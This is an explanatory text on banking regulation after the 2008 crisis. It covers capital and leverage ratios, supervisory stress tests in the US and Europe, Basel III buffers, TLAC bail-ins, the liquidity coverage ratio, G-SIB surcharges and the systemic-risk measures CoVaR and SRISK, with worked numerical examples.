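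### Ratios before failure

Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott pointed out in the *Financial Times* in 2009 that some of the firms that failed or hurriedly sold themselves had reported capital well above the Basel minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets. In their last quarterly results beforehand, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Washington Mutual, Wachovia and Merrill Lynch had all reported total capital of between 12.3% and 16.1%.

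One reason is that reported capital reflects only the losses a bank has already recognised, which in a crisis can be far too few. Another is the risk weights. The next table uses figures that Acharya and colleagues collected on five large conduit sponsors at the start of 2007. Tier 1 capital, the stricter of the two main Basel measures, consisted mostly of shareholders' money and had to be at least 4% of risk-weighted assets.

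| Bank | Tier 1 capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital as a share of total assets | Conduit paper as a share of Tier 1 capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 8.6% | 4.8% | 102% |
| HBOS | 8.1% | 3.8% | 100% |
| ABN Amro | 8.5% | 2.4% | 220% |
| Barclays | 7.7% | 2.3% | 73% |
| Deutsche Bank | 8.5% | 1.5% | 125% |

The five banks look almost identical on the risk-weighted measure, at about twice the minimum, but differ a great deal on the simple one. Neither measure correctly separates the banks that needed rescue from those that didn't. Governments rescued Citigroup, HBOS and two of the three banks that bought ABN Amro in 2007, while Barclays and Deutsche Bank, at the bottom of the table, survived without government capital. Accounting differences explain part of this, because European banks reported their derivatives in a way that made their total assets look larger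 relative to those of American banks.

### The leverage ratio as a predictor

*The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros (2012), examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. It counted 37 as failures because they had gone into resolution, the official process for winding up a failed bank, or needed government help. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. A measure based on the stock market value of the banks' equity distinguished failed banks from survivors better than either ratio.

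By contrast, the speech also reports that among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not reach significance. One explanation Haldane and Madouros offer is that small banks have simpler assets, which risk weights may measure well enough. Another is that American banks were already subject to a leverage limit, which may have pushed some of them into riskier assets, a shift that a leverage ratio cannot detect. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* looked at 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found a similar but milder split. The leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios were useful for smaller ones.

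The second explanation is the most serious objection to using a leverage ratio as the main rule. The ratio may have been a good predictor of failure before 2007 partly because few large banks outside the United States had any reason to manipulate it. If the ratio became the binding limit, a bank could comply by replacing safe assets with risky ones, as banks had done under Basel I. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, by Grill, Lang and Smith, uses a model and data on EU banks to study this, and concludes that banks would take slightly more risk but that the extra capital would more than make up for it.

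The large-bank result also comes from one crisis and 37 failures, some of which depended on a government's decision to step in. Aikman et al. likewise found that simple indicators such as leverage often beat more complex ones for large banks in several countries. Sujit Kapadia and Gerd Gigerenzer worked on both that paper and the research behind the speech, so the two findings are not quite independent.

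Combining measures seems to work better than choosing one. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) calculated the thresholds that would have caught 85% of the banks that failed. Used alone, the leverage ratio needed a threshold of 5% and the risk-weighted ratio needed about 9%. When the two were combined with a measure of stable funding, their thresholds could drop to 4.15% and 5.52%. This makes sense if banks fail in different ways. A bank like Northern Rock, for example, would look worst on its funding. Basel III later added a leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules, as *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* describes, though Haldane and Madouros had wanted the risk-weighted rules to be the backstop for the largest banks.

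### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

American regulators had tied capital to a stress test only once before they tested the largest banks in 2009. The earlier test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies with a public mission to support the mortgage market. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. From 2002, each company had to show every quarter that it could survive ten years of severe losses and large changes in interest rates. In an article published that year in *Fannie Mae Papers*, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" for a company that met this standard.

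Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported far more capital than their supervisory stress test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. On September 6, 2008, the government judged both companies insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion. To find out what had gone wrong, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015).

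The regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. At the end of 2007 the model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, even when Frame and colleagues gave it the actual path of house prices, but about 2% did. In the original data, a borrower with a loan above 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan below 60%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half.

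Under the test's old model, the companies needed capital of 0.51% of these loans by the time of the takeover, just above the separate legal minimum of 0.45%. Under the updated model, they needed 1.7%. A version that also included factors such as credit scores and local unemployment gave about 3.7%, and would have shown a capital shortage almost a year before the takeover.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, which meant a fall of 11%. Prices in the scenario rose by about 2% over the first ten quarters, even though borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. With the actual path of prices after 2006, the improved model would have indicated a shortage two years before the takeover. OFHEO could not have known that path, and a test severe enough to rule out every failure could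 cost more than it saved. Frame and colleagues do not think a test is flawed just because reality turns out worse, but they do criticise the rising prices at the start of the scenario.

Even under their improved model, the companies could have survived the same crash without any capital if it had come two years earlier. This is because the test assumed the companies would take on no new mortgages, whereas more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. GAO auditors reviewed this assumption in 2002 and advised keeping it because any forecast of future lending would be speculative.

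OFHEO published every equation, parameter and scenario because the law required that anyone with the data be able to run the test. Frame and colleagues argue that publication slowed changes to the model and let the companies take risks that it measured badly. OFHEO was also weak, because Congress set its budget every year and the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. These explanations are plausible, but unlike the effect of the old parameters, they are hard to test with data.

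### Counterparty losses, common exposure and runs

Most of the damage seems to have come from common exposure and runs. The conduits are the clearest case. Investors who had lent to them withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars, even though they lost almost nothing. Banks in several countries took losses on the same kinds of mortgage securities without having lent to one another. Limiting what each bank could lend to any other would not have prevented this. A fuller capital charge for the guarantees would have helped, because the banks would have had either fewer conduits or more capital.

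Lehman's bankruptcy is the best test of whether direct losses caused other firms to fail. Its creditors lost large sums, but the losses were spread widely, and no other large bank is known to have failed because of what Lehman owed it. Firms that had sold protection on Lehman's debt also paid much less than feared. The main industry register listed contracts worth $72 billion, but most firms had both bought and sold protection, and net payments came to about $5.2 billion. The Reserve Primary Fund did fail because of a direct loss. It lost at most $785 million, and the run that followed was several hundred times larger than that loss.

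These comparisons probably understate the danger of direct losses, because governments stepped in where they expected the worst losses. The banks that had bought protection on CDOs from AIG received full value, largely funded by a Federal Reserve loan. If AIG had defaulted, the banks would have lost that protection just as the securities were collapsing, and the European banks would also have needed more capital at once, so nobody knows how many would have survived.

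## Stress tests as a crisis tool, 2009 to 2014

By early 2009 the US government had put a lot of money into American banks, but investors still did not trust them. High capital ratios no longer reassured them, because several firms that collapsed in 2008 had reported high ratios too. Investors did not know how much the banks' assets were worth, which banks owned the worst of them, or what the government would do with a bank that was short of capital (Morgan 2011, *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*). In February the Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest banking groups. Supervisors normally keep their examinations secret, but in May they published each bank's results.

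### How a bank stress test works

A stress test starts with a scenario, usually a deep recession lasting two or three years, which supervisors describe with numbers for unemployment, house prices and so on. The bank or its supervisor estimates how much the bank would lose on its loans and trading positions in that scenario, and how much it would earn. Income minus losses gives the change in capital for each quarter. The supervisor then compares the lowest capital ratio during the scenario with a threshold. A bank that falls below it has to raise capital or cut its risks before any such losses occur.

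A hypothetical bank has capital of 60 and risk-weighted assets of 600, so its capital ratio is 10%. The threshold is 5.5%. In the scenario, unemployment rises sharply and house prices fall by a quarter over two years.

1. The bank has mortgages of 400, company loans of 200 and credit card loans of 50. The supervisor estimates that it will lose 4%, 8% and 20% of them, which comes to 16, 16 and 10, or 42 in total.
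2. Markets fall at the start of the scenario, and the bank loses 8 on its trading positions.
3. Interest and fees, less running costs, bring in 3 a quarter.
4. Loan losses build up slowly, peak after a year and then fade, so capital changes as follows:

| Quarter | Income | Loan losses | Trading losses | Capital | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 60 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 52 | 8.7% |
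| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 45 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 39 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 34 | 5.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 32 | 5.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 34 | 5.7% |

The ratio is lowest in the sixth quarter, at 5.3%. The bank needs capital of 33 to meet the threshold but has only 32, so it fails. It would pass if the supervisor looked only at the end of the two years.

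The result depends just as much on other choices. With a threshold of 5% the bank passes, and with 6% it is short by 4. Under the Basel II formula, risk weights also tend to rise in a recession. If the bank's risk-weighted assets grew to 660 by the sixth quarter, its ratio would be 4.8% and it would be short by 4.3. The example leaves out taxes and dividends, and it assumes the bank makes no extra loans and its depositors don't withdraw their money.

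### The American test of 2009

The 19 banking groups held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. Supervisors gave them a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18% to 20% for credit cards, and let them use other figures if they had evidence to support them. The supervisors then checked the banks' estimates against their own and set the final numbers.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put losses in the adverse scenario at $599 billion over two years, on top of about $400 billion the banks had already lost. Projected loan losses were 9.1% of the banks' total loans, a higher rate than American commercial banks had suffered in any two years since 1921, including the Depression.

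To offset the projected losses, the banks could expect $363 billion of income after topping up their reserves. They had already written off $64 billion of those losses when they took over failing rivals. That leaves a net loss of about $172 billion before tax. Subtracting it from the banks' Tier 1 capital of $837 billion leaves capital equal to roughly 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, well above the test's threshold of 6%.

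But the supervisors also set a threshold of 4% for common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that takes losses first. The banks had only $412 billion of it, and the same subtraction leaves about 3.1%. Much of the rest of their Tier 1 capital was preferred shares, whose owners receive a fixed dividend and lose money only after the ordinary shareholders. The Treasury alone owned $216 billion of these. So the banks had enough Tier 1 capital overall but too little common equity. They had to meet both thresholds only at the end of 2010, even if their capital fell lower before then.

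Nine of the 19 banks passed. Based on figures for the end of 2008, the other ten were short of capital by $185 billion, but by May they had reduced this to $75 billion through asset sales, share swaps and higher profits than the scenario assumed. Citigroup accounted for most of the reduction. Its shortfall fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, helped by an offer to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Such a swap brings in no new money, but it turns existing capital into common shares, which absorb losses first. Bank of America had to raise $33.9 billion of the remaining $75 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion and GMAC, a lender to car buyers, $11.5 billion.

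The ten banks had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. The supervisors told them to look for private investors first. If they did not raise enough that way, they could apply to the Treasury's Capital Assistance Program, which offered to buy preferred shares that would turn into common equity when a bank needed it. In November a notice from the Dallas Fed (2009) reported that the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity.

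In *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino studied what investors learned from the exercise. They ran an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return a statistical model predicts. A large difference suggests the announcement contained news. The shares of the ten weak banks had performed much worse than those of the other banks before the Treasury announced the test, so investors seem to have already worked out which banks were short of capital.

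Investors had not worked out how large the weak banks' capital shortages were. When the results came out, the weak banks' shares rose relative to the others, which at first surprised Morgan and colleagues. A likely explanation is that investors had feared larger shortages. To check this, they estimated investors' expectations from each bank's share price reaction to an earlier announcement about how the government would treat weak banks. After allowing for expectations, they found that banks with larger shortages had lower returns. This fits the explanation, though the measure is indirect and the sample has only 19 banks.

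### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In 2010 investors began to doubt whether Greece and some other European governments could repay their debts, and European banks held a lot of that debt. The European Union had run a small stress test in 2009 without publishing each bank's results. In 2010 it tested 91 banks and published the results for each one. Only seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion, according to *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) by CEBS, a committee of national supervisors. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reported that some analysts had expected a shortfall of up to €90 billion.

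Ireland's two largest banks passed. Allied Irish Banks had €352 million more capital than it needed and Bank of Ireland had €933 million more, and their shares rose on the news, as The Irish Times reported in *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. The Irish banking industry collapsed later that year.

A new agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the next test in 2011, with a threshold of 5% for core Tier 1 capital, which was mostly common equity. Based on their capital at the end of 2010, 20 of the 90 banks would have failed, with a total shortage of about €27 billion, according to the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). But banks raised about €50 billion in the first four months of 2011, partly because they knew the test was coming. With that capital included, only eight failed, with a total shortage of €2.5 billion. A high pass rate can therefore make a test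 look less useful than it was.

Allied Irish was among the banks that needed the new capital. The EBA's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011) put its core capital ratio at 3.7% at the end of 2010, only months after it had passed the previous test. In the adverse scenario, the ratio would have fallen to -2.8% without the new capital and finished at 10.0% with it.

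Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, started with a capital ratio of 12.1% and ended the stress scenario at 10.4%. Only 11 of the 90 banks did better. Less than three months later it needed a rescue, in which Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for Dexia's Belgian bank and to provide guarantees, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*.

Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported that the European Commission defended the test by saying the market for government debt had got worse since July. No test can cover everything that might happen afterwards, but the EBA had identified this danger and left it out of the scenario. It warned in July, in the same report as the results, that the government debt crisis might get worse and make it harder for banks to borrow.

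### Why weak banks passed

Government debt is the most obvious reason. The 2010 test reduced the value of Greek government bonds by 23.1%, Irish ones by 12.8% and German ones by 4.7%, but only for bonds that banks held for trading, not those they planned to keep. It also assumed that no government would default. Suppose the invented bank also owned Greek bonds worth 50, of which 10 were for trading. The cut would cost it 2.3, but applying the cut to all the bonds would cost it 11.6, more than a third of the capital it has left at its lowest point.

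In its 2011 stress test, the EBA also required banks to set money aside for government bonds they planned to keep. For the riskiest governments, it assumed a 36% chance of default and a 40% loss on default, so banks needed provisions of about 14.5% of the bonds' value. Provisions for all governments totalled €11.5 billion. The banks had €98.2 billion of exposure to the Greek government alone, so they would have lost about €49 billion if Greece had repaid only half.

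The EBA gave two reasons for this approach. European governments had promised not to let any member state default, so an official test could hardly assume that one would. Greek banks also owned about two-thirds of the Greek debt, and rescue programmes could give them new capital. The second reason is reasonable for direct losses, since banks elsewhere would have lost only about €16 billion of the €49 billion. But a default would have made investors wary of lending to other banks, and the EBA admitted that such indirect effects might be more significant. Its test made funding more expensive but assumed that banks could keep all of it, so a bank could pass even if nobody would lend to it in a real crisis.

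The 2010 test was also mild in other ways. It assumed that the European economy would stagnate in 2010 and shrink by 0.4% in 2011, after a fall of 4.2% in 2009. In this scenario, banks lost 4.4% of their company loans over two years and 2.1% of their loans to households and small firms. These rates look low next to the 9.1% in the American test, even allowing for the different kinds of loans that the two regions' banks held.

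The European test used the same 6% Tier 1 capital threshold as the American test, but had no separate requirement for common equity. That requirement accounted for nearly all of the American capital shortfall. Most of the ten American banks that failed their test would have passed under the European rule.

National supervisors had a lot of influence over the results. In 2010 they ran the test in their own countries. The EBA did more checking in 2011 and found that banks used very different default rates for the same type of loan in the same country. Some banks assumed that their interest income would rise in the scenario, until the EBA capped it. But the EBA still relied on national supervisors to judge the quality of the loans. A supervisor who reported a large shortage would have drawn attention to its own past mistakes, and its government might have had to pay for them. This is a plausible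 motive for leniency, though nobody has shown that it affected the results.

The weakest European governments also could not make the kind of promise the US Treasury had made. Each country was mainly responsible for its own banks. If a government that was struggling to borrow promised to rescue its banks, investors would worry more about its debt, its bonds would fall in price, and banks that owned them would lose money. Publishing a large capital shortage with no credible way to fill it could have started a run, so European officials had a reason to prefer a mild test.

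### The asset quality review of 2014

A stress test usually starts from the capital a bank reports, so it overstates the bank's strength if the bank has been slow to recognise its losses. In 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) was about to take over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, it arranged a review of their assets before testing them.

The review covered 130 banks with 82% of the euro area's banking assets. National supervisors carried it out with outside auditors and valuers, using common definitions, while central ECB teams checked the results. A bank's own auditor and day-to-day supervisor could not review it. The reviewers examined more than 119,000 borrowers and revalued about 170,000 items of collateral, such as buildings.

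The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) shows that reviewers reduced the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion and added €136 billion to total non-performing loans, which are loans that borrowers were not repaying properly or probably would not repay. Many of the banks had not broken any accounting rule, because the rules left room for judgement and countries had used it differently.

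The stress test alone would have shown a capital shortage of €11.2 billion. Starting from the corrected asset values raised this to €21.9 billion, and using the new information about borrowers to project future losses raised it to €24.6 billion. More than half of the shortage would therefore have gone undetected without the review. Twenty-five banks fell short, but by the time the ECB published the results, they had raised enough capital to reduce the shortage to €9.5 billion.

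Some banks looked much worse than before. Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an Italian bank, passed the 2011 test with a ratio of 6.3%. In 2014 it reported a ratio of 10.2%, but the review lowered this to 7.0%, and the adverse scenario lowered it further to -0.1%. Dexia's ratio fell from 16.4% to 5.0%, below the 5.5% threshold, but the bank did not have to raise capital because it was already winding down with a state guarantee.

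The 2014 scenario was also harsher than the one in 2011. The median bank's capital ratio fell by 4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 in 2011, although the ECB cautioned that the two figures were not fully comparable. The test was still fairly lenient on government bonds. If bonds that a bank might sell lost value, only part of the loss counted against its capital, rising from 20% in 2014 to 60% in 2016.

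### Whether the test or the public money restored confidence

The American test has a good reputation, but it came with a promise of public capital, and some people argue that the promise mattered more than the test itself. The share prices that Morgan and colleagues studied offer some support for both this argument and the test's reputation.

Between February 23 and 25, 2009, the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the government would not use the test to nationalise banks. Weak banks' shares rose relative to those of strong banks. The test had produced no results yet, so the rise must have come from news about how the government would treat the banks. This is good evidence for the rival view, although it doesn't show whether investors cared more about the money or Bernanke's assurance.

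Investors already knew the terms of public support when the results came out in May, but prices still moved, and banks with larger capital shortages than expected did worse. This is hard to explain by the promise of capital alone. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner also found that Federal Reserve stress tests provide new information about banks, though Heitz and Wheeler report in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures* that studies of American and European tests have had mixed results.

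In Europe's 2011 stress test, the EBA published detailed figures on every bank's holdings of government debt so that investors could run harsher tests of their own. This did not prevent a crisis at Dexia within months. The test may have failed because there was no promise of public capital, because it left out a government default, which was what investors were most worried about, or for both reasons. The 2014 test was more rigorous, and banks raised €57 billion in the nine months before the ECB published the results. But the worst of the debt crisis was over by then, so the 2014 test is weak evidence of how a strict test would work in a panic.

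The test and the promise probably depended on each other. Because the Treasury had promised to fill any shortage, supervisors could publish bad results with less risk of starting a run. The results gave investors an idea of how much capital the banks would need. Private investors may have bought shares because they believed the test or because they expected the Treasury to step in if it was wrong, so the $77 billion that the banks added does not show whether the test would have worked without the promise.

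## The capital and liquidity rules written after 2010

Before the crisis, a bank could meet the 8% capital minimum with common equity of only 2% of its risk-weighted assets, and no international rule required it to hold enough cash to meet withdrawals in a run. In September 2010 the governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee agreed to raise the common equity minimum to 4.5% and add a 2.5% buffer, according to the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010). Countries began phasing in the new rules, known as Basel III, in 2013.

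### Capital in layers

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* keeps the minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, as in 1988, but is stricter about what counts as capital. At least 4.5 percentage points must be CET1, which is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits. Another 1.5 points can be additional Tier 1, mainly bonds with no repayment date that lose their value or turn into shares when the bank is in trouble. The remaining 2 points can be Tier 2, longer-term debt that ranks behind deposits.

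The conservation buffer is a further 2.5% of CET1 that a bank may run down in bad times. While it does so, it can keep lending but must limit dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. A bank with a CET1 ratio between 6.375% and 7% must retain 40% of its earnings, and the share rises in steps to 100% as the ratio nears 4.5%. Northern Rock, which announced a 30% higher dividend weeks before it needed emergency loans, shows why such a rule might help. The Basel Committee also worries that if a weak bank pays generous dividends to look strong, others may copy it, and the whole industry then pays out capital when it should be saving it.

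The academics who criticised Basel II in 2001 wanted capital to build up in booms but saw no reliable way to time it. Basel III leaves the timing to national authorities, which can set a countercyclical capital buffer, normally between 0 and 2.5%, when they think credit is growing too fast. Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, but cuts apply immediately. Each bank's rate is an average of the rates set in its private borrowers' countries, so a foreign bank faces the same rate on a loan as a local one. In November 2026 the Bank of England kept what appears to be this buffer at 2%, according to Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026).

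G-SIBs need another 1% to 3.5% of CET1, depending on how much damage their failure would do.

All these layers depend on risk weights, so Basel III has two safeguards in case the weights are too low. One is a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, which the Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* justifies as a way to prevent destabilising debt reduction like the forced sales of 2008. G-SIBs must add half their surcharge to this minimum, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs a leverage ratio of at least 4%.

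The other safeguard is the output floor. Banks may still use their own models, but their risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the figure the standard weights give. In the Committee's example, a bank's models give 76 and the standard weights give 140, so the bank has to use 101.5. If it had CET1 capital of 7.6, its CET1 ratio would drop from 10% to about 7.5%. Many countries were slow to adopt this final part of Basel III. By May 2025 about 70% of the Committee's members had adopted it or were about to, according to JD Supra, and Britain had postponed it to January 2027.

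### One bank's requirement

Suppose a G-SIB has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and a surcharge of 2%. A quarter of its private lending, measured by risk, is in a country with a countercyclical buffer of 2%, and the rest is in countries with none, so its own rate is 0.5%. It has to fund itself with at least the following:

| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
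| Minimum CET1 | 4.5% | 45 | Absorbs losses while the bank stays open |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | 25 | Gives the bank room to lose money in a bad year |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0.5% | 5 | Builds up in a credit boom |
| G-SIB surcharge | 2.0% | 20 | Makes an especially costly failure less likely |
| Additional Tier 1 | 1.5% | 15 | Absorbs losses after CET1 |
| Tier 2 | 2.0% | 20 | Absorbs losses if the bank fails |
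| Other loss-absorbing debt | 10.0% | 100 | Provides new capital after a failure |
| Total | 23.0% | 230 | |

The first four layers add up to 95 of CET1, while the old minimum would have been 20. Suppose the bank loses 15 and its CET1 ratio falls from 9.5% to 8%. The rules treat its three buffers as one, divided into four equal bands, and 8% falls in the second band from the top. The bank can continue to operate but must retain 60% of its earnings.

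The bank's Tier 1 capital is 110. If its total exposures are 2,500, the leverage rule requires 4% of that, or 100, so the risk-weighted rule is stricter. If its exposures are 3,000, the leverage rule requires 120 and becomes the stricter rule. This happens when a bank's risk-weighted assets are less than about 36% of its exposures, as they might be at a bank with many mortgages and government bonds.

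Actual requirements vary because national supervisors add their own. In 2025 data on 29 G-SIBs, *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* found that the average CET1 requirement ranged from about 8% to 11% across seven jurisdictions, and the average total capital requirement from almost 12% to almost 17%. These differences may be somewhat smaller than they look, because jurisdictions with lower risk weights often demand higher ratios.

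### Debt that becomes capital

A failed bank still has to make payments and look after deposits, so a government may rescue it even when its owners have lost everything. To avoid such rescues, G-SIBs must meet the Financial Stability Board's standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) as well as Basel III. Banks began to phase in the TLAC standard in January 2019. TLAC combines capital with debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares. Using this debt to rebuild a failing bank is called a bail-in, and is meant to make investors pay instead of taxpayers, as Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) explains.

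Suppose the invented bank loses 150. This wipes out its 130 of CET1, additional Tier 1 and Tier 2, and 20 of its other loss-absorbing debt. The authorities turn the remaining 80 of that debt into shares. The bank now has new owners and capital of about 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and its depositors have lost nothing.

A bank cannot count the same equity toward both its minimum requirements and its buffer. The Committee gives the example of a bank with CET1 of 8%, no additional Tier 1 or Tier 2, and other TLAC debt of 10%. Its CET1 ratio is one point above 7%, the level at which payout limits normally end. But the bank needs all 8% to meet its minimum requirements, so it has no buffer and cannot pay dividends out of its earnings.

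Even if a bank has enough debt to convert, the authorities have to value the losses, keep foreign branches open and persuade other countries to cooperate, perhaps over a weekend. Each G-SIB therefore needs a resolution plan, and its main regulators regularly review whether the plan would work, as the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025) describes. A bail-in also risks contagion, because it passes losses on to any other banks or fragile funds that own the debt. The write-down of Credit Suisse's additional Tier 1 bonds in 2023 tested only part of this process, since it came with a state-backed sale of the bank.

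### Cash for a 30-day run

The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's stock of high-quality liquid assets by the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. In normal times the ratio must be at least 100%. Cash, central bank reserves and the safest government bonds count in full. Somewhat riskier assets count at a discount and can't make up more than 40% of the stock.

The bank does not estimate the run itself. The Basel Committee's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio* sets a rate for each kind of funding, and national supervisors can raise some of them. For an invented bank, the calculation might look like this:

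| Funding | Amount | Share assumed to leave | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured household deposits in everyday accounts | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Other household deposits | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Uninsured company deposits | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Loans from financial firms due within 30 days | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Total | 750 | | 130 |

Households and companies are due to repay 60 of loans during the month. The rule assumes the bank lends half of this out again, so only 30 counts as an inflow. That leaves a net outflow of 100, so the bank needs 100 of liquid assets. A bank can use expected inflows to offset at most 75% of its outflows.

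The high rates apply to the kinds of funding that investors withdrew in 2007 and 2008. A bank that backs a conduit must now assume that investors will renew none of the conduit's maturing paper. It also cannot count on drawing credit lines from other banks, partly because the Committee does not want one bank's shortage to spread to others.

But the rule also lets each bank assume that other financial firms will repay everything they owe it within the month. That assumption is sensible for one bank, but if all banks act on it, they withdraw credit from each other and from hedge funds at the same time. The same rule requires banks to prepare for that outflow, while many other borrowers have no such requirement.

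The net outflow depends heavily on the withdrawal rates assumed for deposits. If all the companies and half of the second group of households withdrew their money, the invented bank's net outflow would be 240 instead of 100. A Basel Committee review of the 2023 bank runs found that the speed and volume of withdrawals had made liquidity risk hard to supervise. The BIS also reports that routine operations and payments during the day used up a significant part of Credit Suisse's liquid assets, leaving less for the withdrawals the ratio is meant to cover.

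Banks may let the ratio fall below 100% in a crisis, since their stock of liquid assets would otherwise be useless. But they must tell their supervisor immediately and explain how long they expect the shortage to last. A bank that fears the news will leak has some reason to hoard cash or sell other assets instead. The payout limits on the capital buffers create a similar problem, because investors also see a dividend cut as a sign that a bank is weak.

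### Scoring a bank's importance

The G-SIB surcharge is meant to make the expected cost of a large bank's failure equal to that of an ordinary bank's. Suppose an ordinary bank's failure would cost the economy 10 and a large bank's would cost 50. If both have a 1% chance of failing, the expected costs are 0.1 and 0.5. To make them equal, the large bank would need enough extra capital to cut its chance of failure to 0.2%.

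The score in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* therefore measures how much harm a failure would do, regardless of how likely it is. It gives a weight of 20% to each of five categories:

- Size is the bank's total exposures, as in the leverage ratio.
- Cross-border activity is its claims and debts outside its home country.
- Interconnectedness is what it lends to and borrows from other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
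- Substitutability is how hard it would be to replace, judged by payments, assets it looks after for clients, underwriting and trading volume.
- Complexity is its derivatives, its securities for trading or sale, and assets whose value is hard to observe.

The five categories contain 13 indicators. For each indicator, the Basel Committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. If a bank scores 300 for size, 500 for cross-border activity, 300 for interconnectedness, 400 for substitutability and 450 for complexity, its average score is 390.

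| Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The Committee wants the top group to stay empty, to deter banks from growing. If a bank entered it, the Committee would add another group with a surcharge of 4.5%. The 2026 list has 29 banks, and only JPMorgan has a surcharge of 2.5% (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG's fell to 1%. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American banks itself.

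Because scores are shares of a total, they show which banks matter most but not whether the system is becoming more dangerous. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics*, a BIS assessment, reports that most of the indicators have grown a lot since 2013, though more slowly in Europe and the Americas. A bank can therefore drop to a lower surcharge without shrinking if banks elsewhere grow faster. The score also doesn't measure common exposure, so two banks with the same loans score no higher than two equally large banks with different loans.

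### CoVaR and SRISK

Economists have tried to measure a firm's contribution to systemic risk from share prices, which are available daily. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, the value-at-risk of the whole financial system given the state of one firm. The firm's contribution, ΔCoVaR, is how much higher the system's value-at-risk is when the firm is in distress than when the firm is in its usual condition. If the system's bad-week loss is 9% in the first case and 5% in the second, ΔCoVaR is 4 percentage points.

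SRISK, developed by Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, turns the question around and estimates how much capital a firm would lack if the whole market crashed:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

D is the firm's debt, W is the stock market value of its equity, L is the share of that value it would be expected to lose in the crash, and k is the capital ratio it should still have afterwards, often 8%. Take two banks that each have debt of 900 and equity worth 100. If the first would lose 60% of its equity value in a crash, its SRISK is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 40, or about 35. If the second would lose 30%, its SRISK is about 8.

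SRISK and ΔCoVaR can rank banks differently. A large bank with plenty of capital may have no SRISK but a high ΔCoVaR, because its shares fall whenever the system is in trouble. This correlation doesn't prove that the bank causes the trouble, since the bank and the system may both be reacting to the same recession. Both measures also need traded shares, so they could not have covered a private hedge fund like LTCM.

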